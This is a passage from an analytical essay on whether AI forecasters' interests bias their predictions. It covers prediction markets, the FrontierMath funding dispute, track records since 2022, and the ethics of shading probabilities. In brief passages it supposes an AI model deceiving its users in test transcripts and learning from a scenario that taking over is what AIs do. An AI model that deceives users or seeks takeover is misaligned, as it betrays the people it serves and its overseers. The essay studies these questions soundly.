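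This error made a prediction about other people's opinions look like a prediction about AI. Outsiders found it because the institute had published the wording of its questions, and the institute accepted their criticism even though it made the headline less striking. These actions are better evidence of neutrality than any claim about the institute's intentions.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

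Metaculus lets volunteers choose which questions to answer. In its Spring 2026 Cup, 1,130 people took part but only 54 forecast more than three-quarters of the questions. People who think AI will transform the world have more reason to answer AI questions, so the site's AI forecasts may lean towards their views.

There is little direct evidence that worried people are overrepresented on forecasting platforms. Hadshar lists a Metaculus forecast of 1.9% for human extinction from AI by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median but below the AI experts'. The Metaculus forecast could be higher than the superforecasters' because worried people are overrepresented, or because the superforecasters' estimate is too low.

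Scoring can't encourage honest forecasts on the extinction question, because nobody would be left to calculate the scores if extinction happened. Forecasters would be scored only if humanity survived, so any answer above 0% could only lose them points. Their best strategy is therefore to answer 0%, whatever they believe. Those who answered 1.9% were presumably not trying to maximize their points, and may have been reporting their beliefs or making a statement.

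Betting real money doesn't solve the problem. Nobody would be alive to collect on a correct bet on extinction, and people who bet on survival must wait so long to be paid that the price is distorted. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2100 if humanity survives. Someone who buys it today for 90 cents earns about 0.14% a year, far less than a savings account pays. Even if every trader thought survival was certain, nobody would have a reason to push the price up, so it could stay at 90 cents for decades, implying a 10% risk of extinction.

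Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so one solution is to pay them in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. At a return of 2% a year above inflation, $100 would grow to about $129 over the 13 years, so the bet favours him only if he puts the risk above about 35%.

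Such bets can reveal very high estimates but not small differences. On the same assumptions, someone who put the risk at 3% could afford to repay up to $133, and someone who put it at 0.38% up to $130. A difference of $3 after 13 years is too small to deter anyone from giving a biased estimate, and it is smaller than the uncertainty over whether the borrower will repay.

Markets work better for questions that resolve soon, such as which company will have the best model next month. Attempts to manipulate them often fail. The economists Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran laboratory markets in which they rewarded some traders for raising the price. The other traders allowed for this, and prices were no less accurate. Real markets are not always so robust. Before the 2012 US presidential election, one trader lost millions of dollars buying Mitt Romney contracts on the exchange Intrade,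 where Romney's chances looked better than on rival exchanges. Nobody knows whether he wanted to influence the election or believed Romney would win.

An AI company or campaign might accept such a loss as an advertising cost if newspapers reported the price. Distorting the price would be cheapest in a market with few traders, or on a question that won't resolve for years, where others have little reason to correct it.

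Insiders create a different problem for prediction markets. Employees at AI labs know about release dates and test results before anyone else, and in February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Insider trading usually makes prices more accurate, but outsiders lose money to insiders, and if those outsiders stop trading, fewer people are left to correct other biases. An employee who can delay a release may also be able to change the outcome they are betting on.

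### Which biases are left

| Method | Bias it reduces | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring against outcomes | Slanted forecasts that resolve soon | Slanted forecasts for distant dates, and any forecast of extinction |
| Selection by track record | Views strong enough to spoil short-run forecasts | Blind spots about unfamiliar or long-run questions |
| Reciprocal scoring | Mistaken beliefs about what others think | Any bias the whole group shares |
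| Exchange of arguments | Ignorance of the other side's reasons | Different assumptions about how the world works |
| Recruited expert panel | Dominance by enthusiastic volunteers | Effects of wording and of whom the organisers invite |
| Prediction market | Errors that traders can soon profit from | Long-run risks, and traders willing to lose money |

Readers can therefore give considerable weight to these methods' forecasts of next year's AI capabilities. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 are more carefully considered than most survey answers, but neither group had anything to lose by being wrong.

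## Do forecasters' errors follow their interests?

Most of the AI forecasts that we can now check predicted slower progress than occurred, including forecasts by people who would have gained attention or support for their cause by exaggerating AI's progress. The leaders of AI companies, who most need investors to believe them, predicted slightly too much progress.

### Who gains from which forecast?

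Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, pays for efforts to reduce the risks of AI and for forecasts that help show how urgent those efforts are. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses forecasts that the foundation commissioned in 2019. The foundation also helped to fund AI Impacts' survey, and it gave $9 million to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress, according to a reply in *casebash's shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. A forecaster who hopes for another grant might think that frightening numbers will please the foundation. But the foundation also uses forecasts to decide how to spend its money, so exaggerated ones would harm it.

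The heads of AI companies have a more obvious motive, since short timelines help their companies raise capital. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article from March 2025, called them "outrageously motivated" to give the shortest timelines they can, and asked why anyone would trust them more than tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco. But they also have reasons not to give timelines that are too short, because investors remember missed dates and frightened legislators may restrict their companies.

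Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, now runs a fund that invests in AI. If he persuades other investors that AGI is close, the shares he already owns may rise even if he is wrong. But he will lose money if AI disappoints for long enough, so the fund is also evidence that he believes his forecast.

Sceptics have stakes too. Gary Marcus is well known for doubting the AI industry's promises, and he would lose that distinction if he came to believe them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has a commercial reason to doubt that AI can match them. When the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI was reaching parity with superforecasters, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison used July 2024 forecasts from superforecasters who worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions. That objection is reasonable even though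 the company has a commercial motive for making it.

### Epoch AI and OpenAI's benchmark

Several of these interests were present at Epoch AI, which seven researchers, including Jaime Sevilla and Tamay Besiroglu, founded in 2022. Epoch announced at its launch that it aimed to improve forecasts of "transformative AI", meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* relied on Epoch's work, although Sevilla, who runs Epoch, disagrees with their outlook.

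In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard, unpublished maths problems. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that Besiroglu apologised after a contractor complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

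Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them and could see all the solutions except 50 that Epoch was holding back. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly. Epoch asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. However, the contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and Epoch admitted it should have done so more systematically.

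Forecasters use FrontierMath scores to settle their predictions, so OpenAI owned a test used to judge forecasts about its own models. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems. Even if it kept that promise, its engineers could have used the problems to choose between versions of a model. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But outsiders could not check the 25% that OpenAI originally reported.

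### From Epoch to Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces and training data for AI. Its stated aim is to automate the whole economy. Barnett had already left Epoch, and the other two were about to leave. Fortune quotes Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, calling Besiroglu "a traitor". Someone else on X took the news as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into the development of frontier models.

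The founders expected AGI much later than most people who worry about it, and one thought it was 30 to 40 years away. A commenter on *aog's shortform* suspected that they were "convincing themselves timelines are long" so that they could work on an exciting project. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, also thought they were wrong, but saw the start-up as a natural consequence of their beliefs. Barnett had been publishing contrarian arguments for years, which supports Mowshowitz's view, although people can also want to start a company for years before they do.

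Critics accused these founders of giving timelines that were too long, though they would normally accuse someone who sells automation of giving ones that are too short. If a stake in an AI start-up can explain an error in either direction, it explains very little. Anyone who suspects a bias should therefore say which direction they expect it to push forecasts before looking at them.

Epoch is also some evidence against the view that funders buy the forecasts they want. Open Philanthropy was its main funder, yet several of Epoch's best-known researchers had longer timelines and worried less about AI than many of the people the foundation supports.

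### Should a forecasting group screen its staff?

After the launch of Mechanize, casebash argued that forecasting groups should be more careful about whom they hire. People who worry less about AI help correct a group's bias, but colleagues will share information freely with them only if they trust them not to use it to speed up AI. Funders might also stop supporting a group whose staff leave to speed up AI.

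A critic replied that Epoch had to either accept that staff will act on their own ideas of what is good for the world, or hire only people who expect AGI soon and think it dangerous, which would bias its forecasts. Another commenter thought this left out people who expect AGI later but still take the risk seriously. casebash proposed hiring people with a range of beliefs but having firm norms, and possibly contracts, against founding start-ups that undermine the group's mission. The critic thought that such contracts were probably illegal and that strong norms would drive away non-conformists.

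The critic's worry is justified even if nobody asks applicants about their timelines. Suppose 100 equally able people might apply, and half of them expect AGI within ten years. If the norm deters 10% of that half and 70% of the other half, 45 people from the first and 15 from the second will apply. Three-quarters of the group's forecasters will then expect AGI within ten years, so the group's median forecast will be under ten years even though everyone reports their beliefs honestly.

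Hiring without any such norm also has a drawback. One commenter worried about optimists whose financial opportunities depend on their staying optimistic, and called this "disparity in returns to optimism" toxic even when the people are honest. A researcher who decides that AI is dangerous can apply for a grant or a job at a charity, but will probably earn less than one who decides that it is safe and raises money to build it.

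### What would bias look like?

Forecasters have an advocacy bias if their forecasts systematically lean towards whatever would support the policy they prefer, whether or not they intend it. If people who want AI to slow down have this bias, they should tend to overestimate the speed of progress. So should company leaders seeking investment, while people who oppose regulation because they think AI is overrated should tend to underestimate the speed of progress.

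Biased forecasters are also likely to revise their forecasts in a predictable direction. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 40% and thinks next year's evidence is equally likely to raise or lower her estimate. If a rise would take it to 60%, a fall must take it to 20%, because 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. If she expects her estimate to rise on average, she should raise it now. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore suspicious, but a short run may be luck. If each revision is equally likely to go up or down, five revisions will all go the same way one time in 16.

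Finally, if interests bias forecasts, people who have seen the same evidence should disagree in ways that match their stakes. This is the weakest of these signs, because people choose jobs partly based on what they already believe. Someone who expects AGI soon is more likely to join an AI company, so a gap between the forecasts of its staff and those of outsiders might have existed before the staff joined.

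### The record since 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the experts had more reason than the superforecasters to exaggerate AI's progress, since many of them moved in circles that worry about it. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what later happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
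|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. These odds exaggerate how wrong both groups were, because one better model can raise several scores at once. Still, the experts underestimated AI rather than exaggerating its progress, even though they expected more of it than the superforecasters did.

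Earlier contests had similar results. Sarma and colleagues recount that in one run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated the pace of progress. In the forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned, people underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated computing power and the number of relevant publications, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The errors therefore went in both directions, and a funder that worries about AI had paid for forecasts that underestimated AI's abilities.

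The broadest recent comparison is by Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who wrote *The case for AGI by 2030*, scored several groups and himself against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Some of the forecasts he checked were:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
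|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
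| AI solves a maths problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (AI researchers' median) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most, so the typical panellist did even worse. The date of 2054, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, was wrong by nearly three decades. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

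Company leaders predicted progress slightly too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. He calls that a small error, but a wait three times as long as predicted may matter to an investor who has to borrow money in the meantime. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata judged this false in September, while readers argued about whether he had meant lines of code or useful work.

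Most of the predictions about 2025 in jessicata's collection overestimated AI, which seems to contradict Todd. Elon Musk, for example, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. But jessicata picked specific, notable predictions, and warned that people who make such predictions tend to expect impressive results. Surveys and panels also include people who expect little from AI, whom social media users rarely quote. Readers who mostly see the boldest quotations will therefore think forecasters expect more from AI than they do.

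The sceptics' record is mixed. Marcus correctly predicted that no AI system would solve more than four of the hard tasks on a list by the end of 2025. But in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, correctly predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that *AI 2027* predicted faster AI progress overall than actually occurred, which is the error you would expect if its authors' worries had biased them. But it underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, forecasting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

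Todd has an interest in this conclusion too, since he had argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030. But he published his own misses along with everyone else's, and anyone can check the scores. A bigger problem is that most of these errors have a common cause. Progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, so a dozen forecasts that missed the acceleration are closer to one mistake than to twelve independent ones. If progress had slowed instead, many of the same people might now seem to have predicted too much. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the milestones that AI researchers had predicted in 2016 and judged the forecasts "just right".

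### Revisions and stakes

Forecasters have revised their dates in both directions, which is hard to reconcile with a steady bias towards alarm. During 2025 many people lengthened their timelines. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that models trained on maths and coding, where answers are easy to check, had not improved as much at messier work. The following spring, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later and then earlier.

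Forecasts of AI's abilities over the next year come closer to showing a predictable pattern, but the errors are underestimates, not the overestimates that alarmism would produce. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by December AI would be able to complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human 24 hours. The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours. Seven weeks later a new model reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The new measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but the title suggests that she had made the same error before, and a forecaster who repeatedly has to raise her estimates should make higher ones from the start.

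Comparing people with different stakes also gives little evidence of bias. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals on its panel. If working in the industry pushed people towards shorter timelines, the industry professionals should have forecast shorter timelines than the other groups. But few employees have as much at stake as a chief executive, and people who agree to join a research panel may be unusually careful.

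A biased source can still be informative if its bias is steady. Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Lifland and colleagues thought the staff probably exaggerated, but used the rate of growth anyway. The estimated gain over working without AI had risen twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If staff had always doubled the true gain, it would also have risen twelvefold, from 0.125 to 1.5. But if they had been accurate at first and doubled it only later, the true gain would have risen sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5. The method therefore overstates growth if staff exaggerate more as the company's value rises.

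### Why were most forecasts too slow?

Much of the slowness looks like ordinary error. Todd describes two of his own mistakes. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024 because he couldn't tell whether the faster one would last. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that assumes steady gains of two percentage points will be far too low a year later. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who answered a survey about that year's benchmarks were mostly close, though they underestimated the score on one cybersecurity test by about 20 points.

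Superforecasters also seem to expect less change in general. In the 2022 tournament, they predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air, the experts more so. Expecting less change made the superforecasters more accurate about green technology and less accurate about AI. The experts may have leant towards technologies they wanted to succeed, but the superforecasters made the same kind of error with less reason to. Predicting no change beat individual forecasters from both groups across the 38 resolved questions, so caution was usually sensible.

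Some people may have given cautious numbers because they feared looking foolish. But AI Impacts' respondents answered anonymously and still predicted that AI would not solve a major maths problem until about 2054. They may have repeated a respectable-sounding answer out of habit, but the simpler explanation is that they believed it.

Forecasters may also want publicity, which can distort forecasts without pushing them all in one direction. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists whose employers pay them for accuracy and for the publicity they bring in when they are right. An economist who gives the same correct forecast as everyone else gets little attention, so some deliberately choose less likely numbers.

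Suppose 20 AI forecasters all believe that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2028, a 30% chance in 2032 and a 20% chance in 2040. Each must name one year, and those who are right share the publicity equally. If everyone names 2028, each can expect 2.5% of the publicity (a 50% chance of a twentieth). Someone who switches to 2040 can expect 20%, because nobody else has named that year. Forecasters will keep switching until ten name 2028, six name 2032 and four name 2040, when each can expect 5% and nobody gains by switching. Their forecasts then differ by up to 12 years, although they all believe the same thing.

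Laster, Bennett and Geoum found support for the model in 20 years of forecasts of US economic growth. Many economists regularly strayed from the consensus, even though the consensus was more accurate than almost all of them. How far they strayed depended on the industry they worked in, as the model predicts. The same motive could widen disagreements about AI, but it can't explain why most AI forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. The motive may also work differently for AI forecasters, because someone who predicts AGI in 2027 gets the headlines in 2025, before anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

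Company leaders probably know more than outsiders about unreleased models, and this knowledge can hide bias in their forecasts. Suppose a chief executive's private information points to a breakthrough in 12 months, but she says eight to impress investors, while an outsider honestly says 24. If the breakthrough takes 12 months, she is wrong by four months and the outsider by 12, so her forecast is more accurate even though she shortened it to suit her interests.

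### Do accurate timelines make a risk estimate more credible?

These results count against the claim that forecasters as a group exaggerated how fast AI would improve. They are weaker evidence about how soon AI will transform the economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. A forecaster who underestimated progress on maths benchmarks could still overestimate how soon most jobs will be automated, because that also depends on employers, laws and robots.

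The resolved questions are even less informative about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including AI, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. An advocate's good record of forecasting benchmark scores is also weak evidence that their extinction estimate is honest, because nobody can check that estimate.

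More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been closer on timing, but that won't show whether their 3% estimate of extinction was too high.

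## Should a forecaster weigh the effects of publishing?

Forecasters have to weigh some effects of publishing when they decide what to forecast, how to word it and when to release it. They can still keep those effects out of the probability they state, and they have both moral and practical reasons to do so. Once readers know that some forecasters adjust their numbers to influence them, they will discount honest forecasts too.

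### Report the number and let others decide

The simplest position is that a forecaster should report what she believes and ignore the consequences. It resembles the value-free ideal in the philosophy of science, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended this ideal on the grounds of democracy and personal autonomy. Voters and their representatives should choose a society's goals, and they can't do that properly if experts have let their own goals influence the findings. On this view, a forecaster may tell a minister that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, but the minister decides whether that is too high.

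Experts are often unsure of the facts, and Betz argues that they should then hedge. They can give a range instead of a single figure, show the results of several models, or state what follows if a disputed assumption is true. If necessary, they can keep weakening the claim until it is as certain as "coal burns". His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, which advises its authors to give a full probability distribution only where scientists understand a process well, and to state where their understanding is poor.

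Heavy hedging can make an AI forecast useless. "It is possible that AGI will arrive by 2030" is very unlikely to be wrong, but a minister can't tell from it whether the chance is 1% or 60%. A forecaster who wants to help has to say something that might be wrong. Hedging doesn't prevent harmful effects either. Even a correct, hedged statement from a respected panel, such as that a rival might have superintelligence by 2030, could lead a government to start a race.

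### When is the evidence good enough?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't do their work without making moral judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

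Suppose a panel must decide whether to warn the public that a new AI model is dangerous. A false alarm would cost $2 billion by delaying a useful product. A missed warning would cost $98 billion in damage that the warning would have prevented. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of warning is 2(1 − p) and the expected cost of keeping quiet is 98p, both in billions of dollars. The panel should therefore warn if

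98p > 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/(2 + 98), or 2%.

If a false alarm costs F and a missed warning costs M, a panel should warn when the probability of danger is above F/(F + M). Suppose a missed warning would cost $98 billion. A panel that expects a false alarm to cause a delay costing $2 billion has a threshold of 2%. Another panel thinks the delay would cost $20 billion, because the model would speed up medical research, so its threshold is 20/118, or about 17%. If both panels put the probability of danger at 10%, the first should warn and the second should not.

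The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists should leave such decisions to the people who use their results. Each panel could publish its 10% and let officials apply their own threshold. Rudner had already considered this suggestion and replied that a scientist who says the probability is 10% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 10%, and must have decided that the evidence for that is good enough. His reply works better against scientists who present a probability as a measured fact than against forecasters, who report how confident they are. A forecaster can honestly call 10% her estimate without first establishing that it is correct.

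In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) found value judgments earlier in the research, where officials may never see them. Her examples come from experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers must choose how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms, and only a better experiment can reduce both errors.

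People who test AI models face similar choices. Suppose they read 1,000 transcripts of a model's work and find 20 in which it clearly deceives its user and 60 that are ambiguous. The rate of deception is 2% if they count only the clear cases and 8% if they include the ambiguous ones. A forecaster who uses their rate also relies on that choice. The testers can publish both figures, as Betz would advise, but ten such either-or choices would produce 1,024 versions of the result. They will have to pick a few, and their selection will depend partly on which mistakes they think matter most.

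Douglas argues that values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they are not themselves evidence. Wanting a pause in AI development, for example, is no reason to think that AGI is near. So although Douglas is a prominent critic of the value-free ideal, her account does not support a forecaster who raises an estimate from 10% to 30% in order to get a pause.

### Does forecasting hide people's choices?

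Inductive risk concerns mistakes, but an accurate forecast can also do harm. Shortly after *AI 2027* appeared, Saffron Huang, a researcher on Anthropic's societal impacts team, objected that trying to predict AI outcomes "accurately" was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In her view, the scenario used its authors' credentials to make its events seem almost inevitable, when it should have shown readers where they could intervene.

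She developed the objection in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation with Jessica Dai. A friend who worked in AI safety had told her that the scenario was depressing. She complained that AI spreads through the scenario's economy as if by itself, although real employers would have to decide to replace their staff. She also found it bleak that humanity's fate depended on whether a committee voted 6–4 or 4–6.

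Huang is right that the story hides many decisions, but this makes it a worse forecast, so it isn't an argument against accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo said in a 2025 interview, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that the probability of exactly this scenario was "extremely small", so a reader who comes away thinking it inevitable has learned something false. People who want to change the future also need to know which decisions matter most, and that requires forecasting too. Huang and Dai would have liked an interactive version that showed how different decisions lead to different futures. This would take more forecasting than the original, because its writers would have to predict the result of each decision.

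Huang also thought the authors should have held the scenario until they could publish it with their policy recommendations. As it turned out, waiting would have delayed the scenario by 15 months, until July 2026, and withheld a warning the authors believed was urgent. Publishing the two together would also have given readers more reason to suspect that the authors had fitted the forecast to the recommendations. The authors could instead have pointed out the most important decisions in the scenario without recommending anything.

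According to Huang, Kokotajlo told her that people would understand the recommendations better once they saw where the world was heading by default. He also argued that there were no "adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to use their influence behind the scenes. He doubted that the scenario would be influential enough to become self-fulfilling, but Huang thought he underestimated his influence.

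### The bus and the cliff

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that AI companies might put *AI 2027* in their investor pitch decks to raise money and develop AI faster. They might also cite it to justify cutting corners on safety, arguing that China or a less careful competitor would otherwise win. This worry kept him "up at night a bit".

He defended publishing anyway, arguing that companies would find other excuses for what they already wanted to do and that the public needed to know where AI was heading. He said he would feel silly telling everyone that their bus was heading for a cliff but that they mustn't talk about it in case the driver accelerated, and that he would rather persuade the driver to brake.

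The evidence that famous forecasts attracted extra money is weak, which fits the first of these reasons. But if the scenario makes little difference to companies, it is unclear why it would affect anyone else, as the second reason assumes. The best answer is that companies already had arguments for going faster, while most voters had not heard the arguments for caution. But some officials had not thought much about racing China to superintelligence either, and the scenario could give them the idea.

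The bus analogy leaves out this problem because everyone on a bus wants to stop before the cliff. Several parties steer AI development, and some of them doubt that the danger exists, while others think that whoever gets closest to it will be rewarded.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if Kokotajlo says nothing. Publishing has a 10% chance of causing a slowdown that cuts the risk to 10%, and a 10% chance of causing a race that raises it to 25%. The expected risk after publication is 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% + 0.1 × 25%, or 19.5%, so he should publish. If a race would instead raise the risk to 35%, the expected risk is 20.5%, and he should not publish. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to base the decision on them. The case for openness is stronger if it rests on the claim that people whose lives are at stake are entitled to hear the warning and decide for themselves how to respond.

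The interviewer, Jasmine Sun, raised another possible effect. AI companies train their models on text from the internet, so a model might learn from *AI 2027* that taking over is what AIs do. Kokotajlo agreed that companies should remove the scenario from their training data, but said nobody should trust a model whose safety depended on its removal. He compared it to finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket, where you should take them out and still refuse to get on board.

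The larger a forecaster's audience, the more reason they have to consider the effects of publishing. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen argues that a prediction's influence depends on how many people it reaches, whether they believe it and how much it matters to them. He worries about predictions with much more influence than their quality warrants, especially when one voice dominates or many influential voices repeat the same mistake, but he doesn't object to influence itself. He wants scientists to anticipate and avoid very harmful effects, but he thinks universities, journals and the press share responsibility for who gets heard.

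More competition between forecasters would help, and Kokotajlo's group tried to encourage it with a contest for other scenarios. The contest received about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo thought most of them were poor. He believes many people at AI companies expect something like *AI 2027* but are too busy building AI to write about it.

### Steering people with a forecast

During the Covid-19 pandemic, philosophers disagreed about whether scientists should be glad when a model affects the outcome it predicts. In *Three ways in which pandemic models may perform a pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) examine an influential model from Imperial College London. They argue that a model can predict badly and still be valuable if it leads people to change their behaviour and slow the disease. But they would credit a model for this effect only afterwards, and they oppose "wishful modelling",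 in which scientists choose a model for the effect they want it to have.

*Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) describes a stricter view, held by Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard, that influencing people is never a legitimate purpose for a model. They think scientists who publish unlikely worst cases to frighten the public into action are rigging a comparison of costs and benefits that the public should make for itself.

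Ortmann identifies four wrongs that scientists may commit when they steer people in this way. An analyst who thinks the risk from AI is 10%, but tells ministers it is 30% to alarm them, commits at least three. She hides that she is campaigning, takes over a decision that belongs to the ministers, and misleads them about the danger. She may also commit the fourth, by bringing about a policy that the public would have rejected if it had known the truth.

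He still thinks that scientists sometimes can't avoid steering people. If a model is already influencing people, scientists can keep using it, replace it or say nothing, and each option will affect people who never agreed to it. His example is the description of climate change as a "tragedy of the commons", in which every country gains by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. The IPCC has endorsed this description with high confidence. If it convinces governments that cooperation is irrational, they will cooperate less, and the description will become more accurate. Ortmann and his colleague Walter Veit therefore favour models that leave more room for cooperation, arguing that the evidence doesn't settle which model is right.

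AI forecasters make a similar choice when they describe relations between the United States and China as a race or as a problem the two countries could solve together. But Ortmann's argument doesn't justify distorting a probability. If every option has effects, at least one of them must be acceptable, and honest reporting is one of them. A forecaster can also say when the evidence fits several models. If two equally credible models put the risk at 10% and 40%, she can publish both figures or their average, 25%. If she publishes only the 40% because it will frighten people, she hides an equally credible estimate.

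### Why known shading fails

Van Basshuysen points out that people are sometimes slow to react, so an exaggerated warning may prevent a disaster that an accurate one would not. But this works only as long as people believe the warning.

Suppose an analyst assesses AI systems for a government. Half of them carry a 10% risk of a serious accident and half carry a 30% risk. Officials know these proportions but can't tell which systems are which, and they require safeguards wherever they think the risk is at least 25%. If the analyst reports honestly, officials will require safeguards for the riskier half. But she wants safeguards for every system, so she reports 30% every time. Once officials realise this, they can learn nothing from her reports. They assume each system carries the average risk of 20% and require no safeguards, even for the riskier half.

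Her shading also harms honest analysts. Suppose that half of all analysts always report 30% and that officials can't tell who they are. Out of 100 reports, 75 will say 30%. Of those, 50 will concern systems that really carry a 30% risk, and 25 will concern systems that carry a 10% risk. The average risk behind a report of 30% is therefore

(50 × 30% + 25 × 10%)/75 = 23.3%.

This is below the officials' threshold, so they will ignore honest warnings along with shaded ones. With these numbers, officials stop acting on warnings once more than a third of analysts shade their reports.

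Reassuring lies have the same problem. If analysts always report 10% to prevent panic, officials have no reason to relax when a system is safer. Regularly exaggerating achieves nothing either, because readers who know an analyst triples every figure will divide by three.

Secret shading might still work, and someone who judges actions only by their results might say that a forecaster should lie if the lie would prevent a catastrophe. To justify lying on those grounds, the forecaster would need to know that readers would react as she hoped and that nobody would find out. One government might respond to a frightening number by regulating AI, and another by racing to develop it. If her estimate is 10% and she thinks that risk justifies safeguards, she can instead publish 10% and argue that the officials' threshold of 25% is too high, because a missed warning would do far more harm than a false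 alarm.

### When is it acceptable to stay silent?

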